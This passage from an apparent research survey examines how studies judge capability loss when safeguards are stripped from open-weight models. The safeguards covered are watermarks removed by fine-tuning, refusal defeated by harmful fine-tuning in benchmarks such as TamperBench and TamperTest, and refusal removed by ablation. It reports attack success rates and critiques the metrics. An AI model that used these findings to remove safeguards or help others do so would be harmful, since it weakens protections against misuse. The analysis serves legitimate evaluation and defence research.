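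Perplexity measures fluency more than ability. Zhao et al. and Bakshi et al. both cite earlier findings that it does not reliably predict how much a watermark hurts task performance, and both add accuracy tests for their watermarked models. In Zhao et al.'s tests, three watermarks had almost no effect on MMLU scores, but their effects differed more on GSM8K and a programming test.

### Fine-tuning that repairs the model

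Unlike random noise, ordinary text contains information about the original model's weights. Gu and colleagues trained a model to imitate a watermarked one, so that its weights produced the watermark without special sampling. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary text could remove the watermark.

Zhao and colleagues measured how such fine-tuning affects quality. They used GaussMark, an earlier watermark that adds secret random noise to a selected part of the weights. They put a strong version of it into Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned the model on web text. The detection rates below are for 200-token texts.

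| Model | Detection rate | Perplexity | Increase over the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, unmarked | 1.0% | 4.92 | – |
| Released, with GaussMark | 97.0% | 5.79 | 17.7% |
| Modified, after 200 updates | 88.8% | 5.66 | 15.0% |
| Modified, after 1,000 updates | 72.6% | 5.37 | 9.1% |

The watermark faded as the text improved, which makes sense because the noise had made the model worse at predicting text, and training on text tends to correct whatever makes predictions worse. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the unmarked model for 200 updates. Its perplexity did not improve (4.97 against 4.92), so the watermarked model probably improved because fine-tuning undid the damage from the watermark.

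A threshold on capability loss does little against this kind of removal. If loss is measured against the released model, the modified model shows none, so no threshold can exclude it. If loss is measured against the original model and perplexity may rise by at most 10%, the modified model passes and the released model fails. A 5% limit would exclude the modified model, but the released model would exceed that limit by even more.

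The result is also relevant to Theorem 1, which assumes that the adversary does not know in which direction the original lies. GaussMark is a different scheme from the one in the theorem, but web text evidently gave the adversary some information about that direction.

The removal was incomplete, since the detector still caught 72.6% of the texts. A single text would pass as human about a quarter of the time, but someone who published many would soon be caught. Detection also depends on text length. For MarkTune, the watermark that Zhao and colleagues propose, the detection rate before any attack was 41.4% at 50 tokens and 96.4% at 200. Anyone claiming that a watermark is gone therefore needs to state both the text length and the false-alarm rate.

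MarkTune also starts from random noise in the weights, but then trains the model to raise the detector's score while still predicting human text well. Its perplexity at release was 5.04, 2.4% above the original. Further fine-tuning on web text reduced its detection rate to 73.0% after 1,500 updates, about the same as for GaussMark, though this fine-tuning was lighter and trained a small set of added weights. Zhao and colleagues report only detection rates for that test, so its effect on text quality is unknown.

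The experiments include both detection rate and perplexity for some routine modifications. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, lowered the detection rate to 83.8% and raised perplexity to 5.49. That is 11.6% above the original model and 8.9% above the released model, so the increase exceeds a 10% limit only when measured against the original. With 500 texts, the standard error of the average is about 0.07, which puts 5.49 within roughly one standard error of the limit for either model. The percentages are also hard to compare with those in studies that measure accuracy, because a 10% rise in perplexity does not correspond to a 10% fall in accuracy.

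### Detection rates without a quality score

Bakshi and colleagues tested more kinds of modification but reported less about quality. They compared OpenStamp, their watermark in the final layer, with three others: GaussMark, a scheme from Christ and colleagues, and a watermark that a model had learned by imitation. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to about 60 million tokens of web text, detection declined for all four, and OpenStamp kept the highest detection rate.

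They also fine-tuned the watermarked models on a dataset of instructions and answers, as people often do with a newly released model. The OpenStamp detector then identified 100% of continuations of news articles but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. For GaussMark, the rates were 77.5% and 30.1%. A researcher who tested only news text would wrongly conclude that the OpenStamp watermark had survived fine-tuning intact.

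Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which people do to save memory, left OpenStamp's detection rate at 100% and hardly affected the other three watermarks. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger effect on MarkTune, whose detection rate fell from 96.4% to 75.4% after rounding to 8 bits. They used a different watermark and a different model, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The OpenStamp experiments measured the watermarked model's quality only before anyone modified it. Bakshi and colleagues report its perplexity, as scored by the larger Llama-2-13B, and its accuracy on three tests, which cover science questions, yes-or-no questions and sentence completion. The accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unmarked model. So the watermark reduces capability little, but these results do not measure how much capability was lost in the later fine-tuning.

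The missing quality score matters for the detection rate of 69.9%, but not where the detector still identifies every text, because there the removal failed. Training on instructions usually makes a model of this kind more useful, so the watermark may have weakened without making the model less useful, but this cannot be determined from detection rates alone.

In another test, Bakshi and colleagues replaced the whole final layer, which holds the watermark, with random weights and retrained only that layer. This certainly destroys the watermark, so only the model's quality is in doubt. After retraining on 800 million tokens, the modified model had a perplexity of about 352, compared with 15.1 for the watermarked model. The modified model would fail any sensible loss threshold, but the result applies only to this way of rebuilding the layer.

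### A removal near the threshold

One robotics result is close enough to the usual loss thresholds that the choice of threshold matters. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concerns models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. These models generate each short sequence of movements from random noise. The owner replaces some of this noise with numbers generated from a secret key, and later tries to recover those numbers from the movements.

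This watermark is in the sampling process, not in the weights. Liu and colleagues designed it for services that keep the weights hidden. It is relevant here because they also tested an adversary who changes the weights while the keyed sampling continues, and they measured both the watermark and the model's ability afterwards.

The experiments used two safeguard tests. Detection checks whether a robot carries the owner's key. Identification is stricter, because the right key must score highest among 33 candidates and exceed a cut-off that unmarked robots rarely reach. An owner who gives each customer a different key needs identification to trace a leaked copy.

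The adversary fine-tuned the model to lower the key's score while keeping the robot's movements close to the original ones. Liu and colleagues tried this with two models on two sets of tasks. In three of the four combinations, the attack did not usefully remove the watermark. In one of these, identification fell only when the robot's success rate had dropped to 44% or below. In the fourth combination, LingBot-VA on tasks for two-armed robots, identification fell from 0.999 to 0.570 while task success fell from 82% to 66%.

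The success rate falls from 82% to 66%, a loss of 16 percentage points, or 19.5% in relative terms. With a 10% limit on the relative drop, the modified model would need a success rate of at least 73.8%, so it fails. With a 20% limit, it would need 65.6%, so it passes by 0.4 points. Rounding could reverse that last result, because true values of 82.4% and 65.5% would give a relative drop of 20.5%.

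The reference score is uncertain too. In the paper's main results, the same model on the same set of tasks succeeds 57% of the time without the watermark and 53% with it. The removal experiment presumably used a different selection of tasks. With 57% as the reference, one would conclude that the attack had improved the model.

Detection barely changed. Liu and colleagues report it as the probability that a group of runs from a marked robot scores higher than a group from an unmarked one, and that probability stayed at 0.999. If detection is the test of whether the safeguard remains, the removal failed regardless of the threshold for capability loss.

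| Safeguard test | Score after the attack | Verdict with a 10% limit | Verdict with a 20% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 0.570 | Fails | Succeeds, if 0.570 counts as removed |
| Detection | 0.999 | Fails | Fails |

Liu and colleagues do not specify how low the score must fall for identification to count as removed, and at 0.570 the owner still traces the right key in more than half of attempts. The owner may also be able to raise that score by watching the robot for longer. In a separate test on a compressed model, identification rose from 0.34 with 16 runs to 1.00 with 64.

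## Attack benchmarks that limit or score capability loss

The watermark studies each cover a few models and measure quality in their own ways. Researchers have built benchmarks for refusal and dangerous knowledge that run the same attacks on many models and apply the same rule about capability loss to each. TamperBench (Hossain and colleagues) uses a fixed threshold for capability loss. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplies a safety score by a capability score instead of setting a threshold.

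### A 10% limit on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The models include base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens refusal. The remaining attack adjusts the numerical form of the input without changing the weights.

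For each pair of a model and a fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials with different training settings, for a total of 6,720 modified models. The attack on inputs was too expensive to repeat this way. They discarded every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10% of the unattacked model's score, then kept the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT.

Under this rule, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 with at least one attack. For example, a model that complied with 82% of the requests would score 0.74 if its answers averaged 0.9 for specificity and convincingness. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of trials on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

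Hossain and colleagues set the limit because Qwen3-8B collapsed, as described earlier, when they selected for harmfulness alone. They present the limit as a practical precaution against overfitting to the safety metric, not as a general requirement for a successful attack.

The optimisation program searched only for settings that maximised harmfulness, and the researchers applied the capability limit afterwards. Some of the 40 trials therefore probably tested settings that badly damaged the model's capabilities. An attacker who searched for harmfulness and capability together might well do better, so 0.74 is closer to a lower bound on the worst case than to an estimate of it.

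Every trial that meets the stricter limit also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot lower the highest harmfulness score. The finding that all 21 models exceed 0.74 therefore also holds at 20%. It might not hold at 2% or 5%, and Hossain and colleagues report results only for 10%, 20% and no limit.

The limit matters more for comparisons between models. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, average harmfulness rose most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Some of the most harmful versions of these two models had lost between 10% and 20% of their MMLU-Pro score, so the stricter limit had excluded them. The two models had seemed resistant partly because they tended to lose capability under attack. Even at the looser limits, the Qwen3 models with assistant training ended up less harmful than their base versions.

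Differences in ability also affect the harmfulness score directly. After the attacks, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models refused about as often as their base versions, but they were usually more harmful because they wrote better answers.

It is unclear whether attacks on base models remove any safeguards. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from a Llama base model with one billion weights before a fine-tuning attack, and ten after it. Before the attack, nine responses continued the user's text without replying, and one was incoherent. After the attack, eight contained a reply. Much of the increase in the model's harmfulness may come from learning to answer questions at all.

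Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.64 before any attack and 0.90 afterwards. Its final score is among the highest in the benchmark, but most of that harmfulness was already present at release.

The assessment of a defence can also change as attacks improve, even if the limit stays the same. In the abstract of an earlier version, Hossain and colleagues described a defence called Triplet as often the most robust and the best at preserving capability. They later strengthened the attacks and kept the 10% limit. In the newer results, the model with this defence, now called CRL, has a worst-case harmfulness of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

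### Whether MMLU-Pro can stand in for other tests

A model can keep its exam knowledge and lose other abilities. To see how often this happens, Hossain and colleagues ran further tests on 48 combinations of a model and an attack. In 28 of them, the MMLU-Pro score had dropped by at least 10%. Depending on the test, scores for coding, instruction following, conversation and mathematics had also dropped by at least 10% in 22 to 25 of those 28 cases (79% to 89%).

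This is decent evidence that a model that fails the limit is damaged. The main results, however, consist of models that passed. The 28 cases cannot show how often another ability collapsed in such models while their MMLU-Pro scores stayed stable, because those 28 are the ones the limit is meant to exclude.

The correlations are more informative because they use all 48 combinations. The change in MMLU-Pro score correlates with the changes in five other capability tests at 0.46 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the combinations in the same order. These correlations are moderate, so a modified model could pass on MMLU-Pro even if it has become much worse at something else.

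MMLU-Pro scores correlate most weakly with scores in the subjects that matter most for some kinds of misuse. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, were uncorrelated with MMLU-Pro scores. WMDP scores moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by smaller amounts. A 10% drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of whether the modified model has kept the skills needed to help with a biological weapon.

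The choice of stand-in also seems to depend on the models. An earlier comparison by Hossain and colleagues used 16 modified models, all made from Qwen3-4B or its base version. MMLU-Pro tracked a test of simple programming closely in that comparison, but tracked mathematics only weakly. In the larger comparison, however, mathematics was among the good stand-ins and the programming test was among the poor ones. Hossain and colleagues now suggest that combining several tests would give the most robust measure.

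### A limit that starts from a damaged model

TamperBench measures capability loss relative to the unattacked version of the same model, even if a defence has already damaged that version. The clearest case is the TAR-defended Llama model mentioned earlier, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro at release, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

A tenth of 18% is 1.8 points, or ten of the 560 questions, which is within sampling error. The defended model had already lost 27 of the undefended model's 45 points, or 60%, before anyone attacked it. If the undefended model were the reference and the limit were 10%, an attack could succeed only by raising the defended model's score to more than twice what it was at release.

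Neither reference model is a satisfactory baseline on its own. Measuring loss from the undefended model again lets a defence pass by ruining the model before release, because no attack can then meet the capability condition. If researchers measure loss from the released model, an attack on a ruined model can count as a success even though the resulting model is barely useful. Researchers therefore have to report separately how much capability the defence itself removes. Hossain and colleagues report this, but their pass-or-fail rule does not use it.

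The damage also makes the harmfulness scores hard to interpret. TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76. Since StrongREJECT scores partly reflect capability, a model that has lost much of its ability could score this much lower without refusing more often.

Some of the 60% loss comes from answer format, because the undefended model always gave a letter and the TAR model often did not. Based on the judge model's regrading described earlier, format explains about 6 of the 27 missing points. (The paper's main text gives 8 points, but the scores in its appendix work out to 6.) The remaining loss of 21 points, or 47%, is still more than twice the looser of the two limits.

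Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, show the problem in a more extreme form. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, these two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is worse than guessing. The damaged models often copied an answer from the examples in the prompt.

For a model that scores 8%, a 10% limit allows a loss of 0.8 points, and a model that chose answers at random would easily pass. Yet after harmful attacks, these models still had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70. They may have been able to write specific and convincing text despite their low test scores, or the attacks may have restored some of their ability. A limit that only checks for a drop in score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

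Hossain and colleagues also trained a model on the same data without the special step that defines CTRL, and it behaved in the same way. CTRL's result therefore apparently came from the data or the training settings, which they suggest may need adjusting.

The benchmark's rules are also looser for defences than for attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences, choosing the settings that gave the lowest harmfulness after an attack, with no limit on capability loss. For a defence called Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned version scored 8 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the undefended model, and the default version scored 14 points lower. The 8-point drop is a relative loss of about 18%, so an attack that caused the same loss would have failed the 10% test.

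### Safety times capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed do not use the threshold. They study dangerous knowledge and fine-tune each of eleven models in four ways on biology texts and conversations. Each run lasts 500 updates, and they test the model at the start and after every 100.

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. After $t$ updates, the tamper resistance score (TRS) is the product of the two, and the tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds it up over a run of $T$ updates:

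$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t), \qquad \text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\, dt$$

If the integral is taken literally, a constant score of 0.3 over 500 updates would give 150. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the run, with the integral divided by $T$.

Dahlgren and Muhamed prefer a product to an ordinary mean because it penalizes extreme failure in either safety or capability. A model that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on capability has the same mean as one that scores 0.5 on both. Their products are 0.09 and 0.25, which better reflects the low value of a safe but useless model.

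The TRI also multiplies safety by capability at each test rather than at the end, so a model scores well only if both are high at the same time. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 for half of the run, and the reverse for the other half. Both average 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25. But the product at every test is 0.09, so the TRI is 0.09.

Another argument is that testing a model only before and after an attack doesn't show what happens in between. A model that stays safe for 400 updates is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during the attack.

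| Rank | Model | Defence | TRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
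| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

The two models at the top are small and have no special defence, so they are unlikely to resist tampering better than models that researchers trained to do so. They are more likely at the top because they know less about hazardous biology.

Under this formula, a less accurate model can score higher than a more accurate one. If a model had the same accuracy $x$ on the hazard questions and on the capability tests, its score would be $x(1-x)$. This is highest at 50% accuracy, so a model that gets 70% right scores lower than one that gets 50% right. Actual models do better on the capability tests than on WMDP, but the ranking shows a similar pattern. In the Qwen3 family, the middle-sized model scores 0.334, while the smaller and larger ones score 0.277 and 0.284. Among the undefended Llama models, the score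 rises from 0.194 to 0.320 between 1 and 3 billion weights, and then stops rising.

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that tamper resistance appears unrelated to model size, and suggest that Phi-3 may rank first because of its synthetic training data. They could be right about Phi-3. A model that still has little knowledge of hazardous biology after 500 updates is less useful to an attacker, whatever the cause. But TRI does not subtract the model's level before the attack, so it does not measure how much the attack changed the model. A model that never had the knowledge could get the same TRI as one whose safeguard withstood the attack.

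A model that always guesses on four-option tests has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, so its score, the product of the two, is roughly 0.19. That is nearly as high as the tenth-ranked model's score and well above the TAR model's.

The TAR model's results are strange because they are worse than guessing. Dahlgren and Muhamed report an average safety of 0.917, which means the model answered only 8.3% of the hazard questions correctly, against about 25% from guessing. Its average capability, 0.144, is also well below what guessing should give.

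The model had probably stopped answering properly. If its valid answers were at least as good as guesses, no more than a third of its answers to the hazard questions can have been valid. This would fit with the missing answer letters that Hossain and colleagues found in a TAR model, though the rate there was much lower. A missing answer counts as wrong, and a wrong answer to a hazard question counts as safe, so missing answers raise the safety score and lower the capability score. The safety score of 0.917 is therefore not a credible measure of missing knowledge, although Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the result as safety at the expense of functionality.

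Their paper also gives two different scores for this model, 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text, though the model comes last with either. Multiplying the averages for safety and capability gives 0.132. The average of the products can be higher than this if safety and capability rise and fall together, so either published score could be correct, but not both.

Small differences do matter elsewhere in the ranking. Dahlgren and Muhamed write that the LAT defence outperforms the undefended baseline, but the difference is 0.005. In a separate check, changing one training setting of the attack lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.314 to 0.292, a drop more than four times as large as that difference. The lower score would also move this model behind the one with the RR defence.

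The undefended baseline is also the wrong model, because it is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while all three defended models come from the earlier Llama 3 8B Instruct. The ranking has no undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a gap between a defended model and the baseline could come from the defence or from the difference between the two releases.

A deeper problem is that the product of safety and capability in *TamperTest* lowers a defended model's score when an attack ruins the model, whereas TamperBench counts that as a failure for the attacker. Suppose one attack leaves a model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, which means it is only guessing. Another attack leaves a different model with a safety of 0.3 and a capability of 0.6, which means it has the dangerous knowledge and can use it. For the attacker, the first attack failed completely and the second succeeded, but the scores are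 almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.18.

This follows from the definition Dahlgren and Muhamed use, in which a tamper-resistant model must keep its general capabilities during fine-tuning. That requirement makes sense if one also cares about honest users, who want to adapt the model without breaking it. But it makes the score a poor measure of what an attacker can get, particularly for defences that aim to make the model collapse under attack.

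The average over the run also reflects the defender's view, since an attacker needs only one good version of the model and can discard the rest. The average depends on the length of the run too. A model that stays safe for 400 updates and then fails has been safe for 80% of a 500-update run, but for only 10% of a 4,000-update run.

### Whole curves

Another option is to report harmfulness and capability side by side as the attack proceeds, instead of using a limit or a combined score. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) did this for six defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The study attacked each defended model and its undefended counterpart at three training speeds. Each run lasted 3,375 updates, nearly seven times as long as in *TamperTest*, and included tests of the model at 21 points.

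Their harmfulness score is the average StrongREJECT rating of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. Capability is average accuracy on 600 questions from four tests. In all 72 runs with a defended model, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and capability rose in some runs and fell in others. The table gives four examples, all at the highest training speed. Its last column is the result of applying the *TamperTest* formula to the final result, with one minus harmfulness as the safety score.

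| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Capability, from release to end | Relative drop | Safety × capability at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 | 12.7% | 0.24 |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 | None (19% gain) | 0.33 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 | 11.1% | At least 0.35 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 | 44.0% | 0.19 |

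CTRAP is a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, and it only partly succeeded on Zephyr. Compared with the defended model at release, the final version fails a 10% limit on capability loss but passes a 20% limit. Compared with the undefended Zephyr, its capability is 24.5% lower, so it fails both. More than half of that loss was already present at release, because the defence had reduced capability from 0.664 to 0.574.

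An attacker need not use the final version either. Harmfulness may have been high at an earlier point, before capability had fallen by 10%. Readers can look for such a point only if the report includes the full curve, not just the final scores.

On Llama-2 defended with Vaccine, the attack made the model more capable as well as more harmful. No limit on capability loss measured from the released model could exclude this result, or the fine-tuning in the previous section that improved a watermarked model's text. The attack may have repaired damage from the defence, or fine-tuning may have made the model better at the format of the tests.

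VAA on Zephyr looks like the most successful defence of the four, because harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any training speed. But the defended model started with 36% lower capability than the undefended one. As with TAR, it is hard to tell how much of the low harmfulness comes from refusal and how much from a weaker model. Zloczower and colleagues also caution that a longer attack might succeed.

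With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped to 0.255, about chance level for four-option questions. The attacker ended up with a model of little use. Yet VAA's product of 0.19 is the lowest in the table, below the 0.24 for CTRAP on Zephyr, where the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and about twice as accurate. So the problem with the *TamperTest* formula also appears in real results.

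A fixed limit, at least one of 20%, would handle that pair of runs better because it would accept the modified Zephyr and reject the modified Qwen3. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close each case was to the limit. In the CTRAP case, the attack failed under the 10% rule because capability was 0.501, only 1.6 points below the minimum of 0.517, so a slightly looser limit would reverse the result.

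A combined score has no such cutoff, but it trades capability against safety at a fixed rate. In a plain product, a 10% relative loss of capability cancels out an 11% relative gain in safety. Dahlgren and Muhamed note that raising the two parts to different powers can give one of them more weight. The formula doesn't determine which powers to use, so the choice is as much a convention as a 10% threshold, and harder for readers to notice.

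With a full curve, readers can apply whatever limit suits the misuse they are considering. They can also switch to another reference model if the undefended model's curve is included, as in the work of Zloczower and colleagues. On Llama-3.1 at the highest training speed, for example, the defences made almost no difference to harmfulness by the end of the attack. The six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model with 0.528.

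Attacks can sometimes be compared without setting a limit on capability loss. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares two kinds of attack by their frontiers, where a frontier is the set of results that no other result beats on both harmfulness and capability. One kind of attack reached results beyond the other's frontier. If one frontier lies entirely outside the other, the attacks rank in the same order at every limit, but if the frontiers cross, the order depends on how much capability loss one accepts, and a single ranking would hide this.

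A frontier shows only the best results the researchers found, though. Hossain and colleagues plotted harmfulness against MMLU-Pro for 70 trials of one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best trials scored about 0.63 for harmfulness. With more harmful training data, the best trials reached about 0.7 at comparable capability. The first plot showed the limit of only one version of the attack, so a defender who took it for the model's limit would have underestimated how harmful the model could become.

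Curves can also look more precise than they are. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once at each training speed, so some of the bends could be due to chance. Their capability axis averages a few tests, including TruthfulQA, whose score may fall simply because refusal training is gone. They also used the same 600 questions to choose settings for some of the defences, which could make those defended models look more capable at release than they would on new questions. Any drop measured from that starting point would then look too large.

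## Comparisons of published models with refusal removed

For the benchmarks above, researchers modified the models themselves, but anyone can also download models with refusal already ablated. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tests whether ablation removes refusal and changes nothing else, as it is reputed to. Comparisons between a modified model and its original usually use accuracy on standard tests or KL divergence, which takes much less computing. The two measures often disagree, and some changes are easy to miss with either.

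### What KL divergence measures

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the original gives to token $v$, and $Q(v)$ the probability that the modified model gives it. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers average it over many prompts. In work on refusal ablation, they often use only the first token of the answer.

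The average KL divergence between the original and modified models depends on the prompts. Suppose it is 0.02 nats on harmless prompts, and that on harmful ones the original model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and the modified model with probability 0.05. If we count only whether the model starts a refusal, the KL on a harmful prompt is about 2.65 nats. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful, the average would rise from 0.02 to 0.28 nats, with no change to either model.

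Using only harmless prompts avoids that problem, but the choice of text still affects what a given KL value means. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of tokens at which a copy's top choice differed was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts. A KL of 0.1 nats may therefore correspond to far more changed choices in one study than in another.

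A small KL can also hide a changed answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the probability of the right one falls from 0.55 to 0.45. The KL divergence is

$$0.55 \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45 \log\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

When a model only slightly favors the right answer, a change with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats can make it favor a wrong one. A model that always gives its preferred answer then gets the question wrong. If the probability of the right answer instead falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the KL divergence is about 0.46 nats, 23 times as large, but the answer stays the same. On a test made up entirely of close calls like the first example, accuracy could fall from 100% to zero at an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Real tests aren't made up entirely of close calls, but a model is unsure about some questions in any test, and its answers to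 those change most easily.

### Answers that change in both directions

Accuracy can also hide changed answers, because questions a model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted both kinds of change, called flips, in compressed models. Across seven tests and six ways of storing weights with fewer bits, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

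Dutta and colleagues found that damage to a model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the model was less sure of the wrong ones in the first place. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, and 13.2% of the wrong ones. This difference can offset the reason one would expect damage to turn more right answers wrong than the reverse, which is that on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right.

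If the original model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, these rates would mean that 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change to a different option. If about a third of those 53 change to the right option, the model gains 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls only from 60.0% to 58.8%, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

How much the flips matter depends on what the model is for. Someone who compresses a model wants it to behave like the original, so every flip is a defect. Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with many flips were significantly worse in conversation. Someone misusing a model doesn't need it to match the original, and would probably care more about the net loss of 12 correct answers in 1,000.

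Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If $V$ of $N$ answers flip and a share $f$ of the flips are gains, then

$$\text{modified score} = \text{original score} + \frac{V(2f - 1)}{N}$$

In the example, $V = 48$ and $f = 18/48$, which gives the loss of 1.2 points.

Nikolić and colleagues compared KL with test scores and with the number of flips (changed answers) in 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across all 28, a higher KL generally went with a lower average score on the capability tests (a rank correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, that correlation was 0.00, but the correlation between KL and flips was 0.94. So for these versions, KL indicated how many answers had changed but not whether the changes were for the better. The lack of correlation with test scores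 is partly a result of how they chose the group, because they set its boundary where that correlation stopped being significant. That doesn't explain the 0.94 correlation with flips, though the corresponding figure on a second model was only 0.55.

Felicio gives a more extreme case. Two versions of Gemma-3-4B, with different weights set to zero, had the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of next-token choices. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

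Most of this evidence comes from compression, which disturbs a model fairly indiscriminately. Refusal ablation removes a chosen direction, so it needs to be tested separately.

### Whether KL predicted the loss

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied four published tools for removing refusal to sixteen chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion weights, though not every tool to every model. The paper gives capability scores from before and after the edit for three of the tools on three of the models. Averaged over the three models, GSM8K scores changed by −0.13 points with one tool, −0.28 with another and −7.81 with the third.

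Most of that last figure comes from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. With the other two tools, its score changed by +1.5 and −0.4 points, so ablating refusal doesn't have to reduce its arithmetic ability. However, Young reports refusal rates only for the tool with the large losses, so the edits that did less damage may also have removed less refusal.

For that same tool, Young measured first-token KL on 100 harmless prompts in eight models, and got values from 0.043 to 1.646 nats. Three of these models also have scores from before and after:

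| Model | First-token KL | GSM8K, before and after | Relative drop, GSM8K | Relative drop, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.6% to 40.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.9% to 52.1% | 26.5% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.5% to 48.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

KL divergence did not predict the loss here. Mistral-7B had the highest KL of the three but lost almost nothing. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest KL of all eight models, well inside the range Young describes as excellent preservation (below 0.1), but lost a tenth of its GSM8K score.

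Three models are too few to establish much, and none of them has a KL near the top of the range. The two models with a KL above 1.6 have no capability scores. They still refused 42 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, so a high KL does not show that refusal was thoroughly removed.

Two of these models would pass or fail depending on the test used. On MMLU, all three easily pass a 10% limit on the relative drop. On GSM8K, Yi-1.5-9B fails even a 20% limit, and DeepSeek-7B narrowly fails the 10% limit, scoring 40.11% when it needed 40.12%.

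A larger study a year later, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), is a better test. Young made refusal-ablated versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights and accepted a version only if its first-token KL on harmless prompts was at most 0.1 nats. Young then ran five capability tests covering knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and programming.

Across 56 modified models, first-token KL had effectively no rank correlation (−0.03) with the change in average score. The two models with the largest losses were both within the KL limit. A version of Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average and 53.0 points on HumanEval, a programming test. A version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.4 and 19.2 points on the two programming tests, but an average of less than 3 points on the other three tests.

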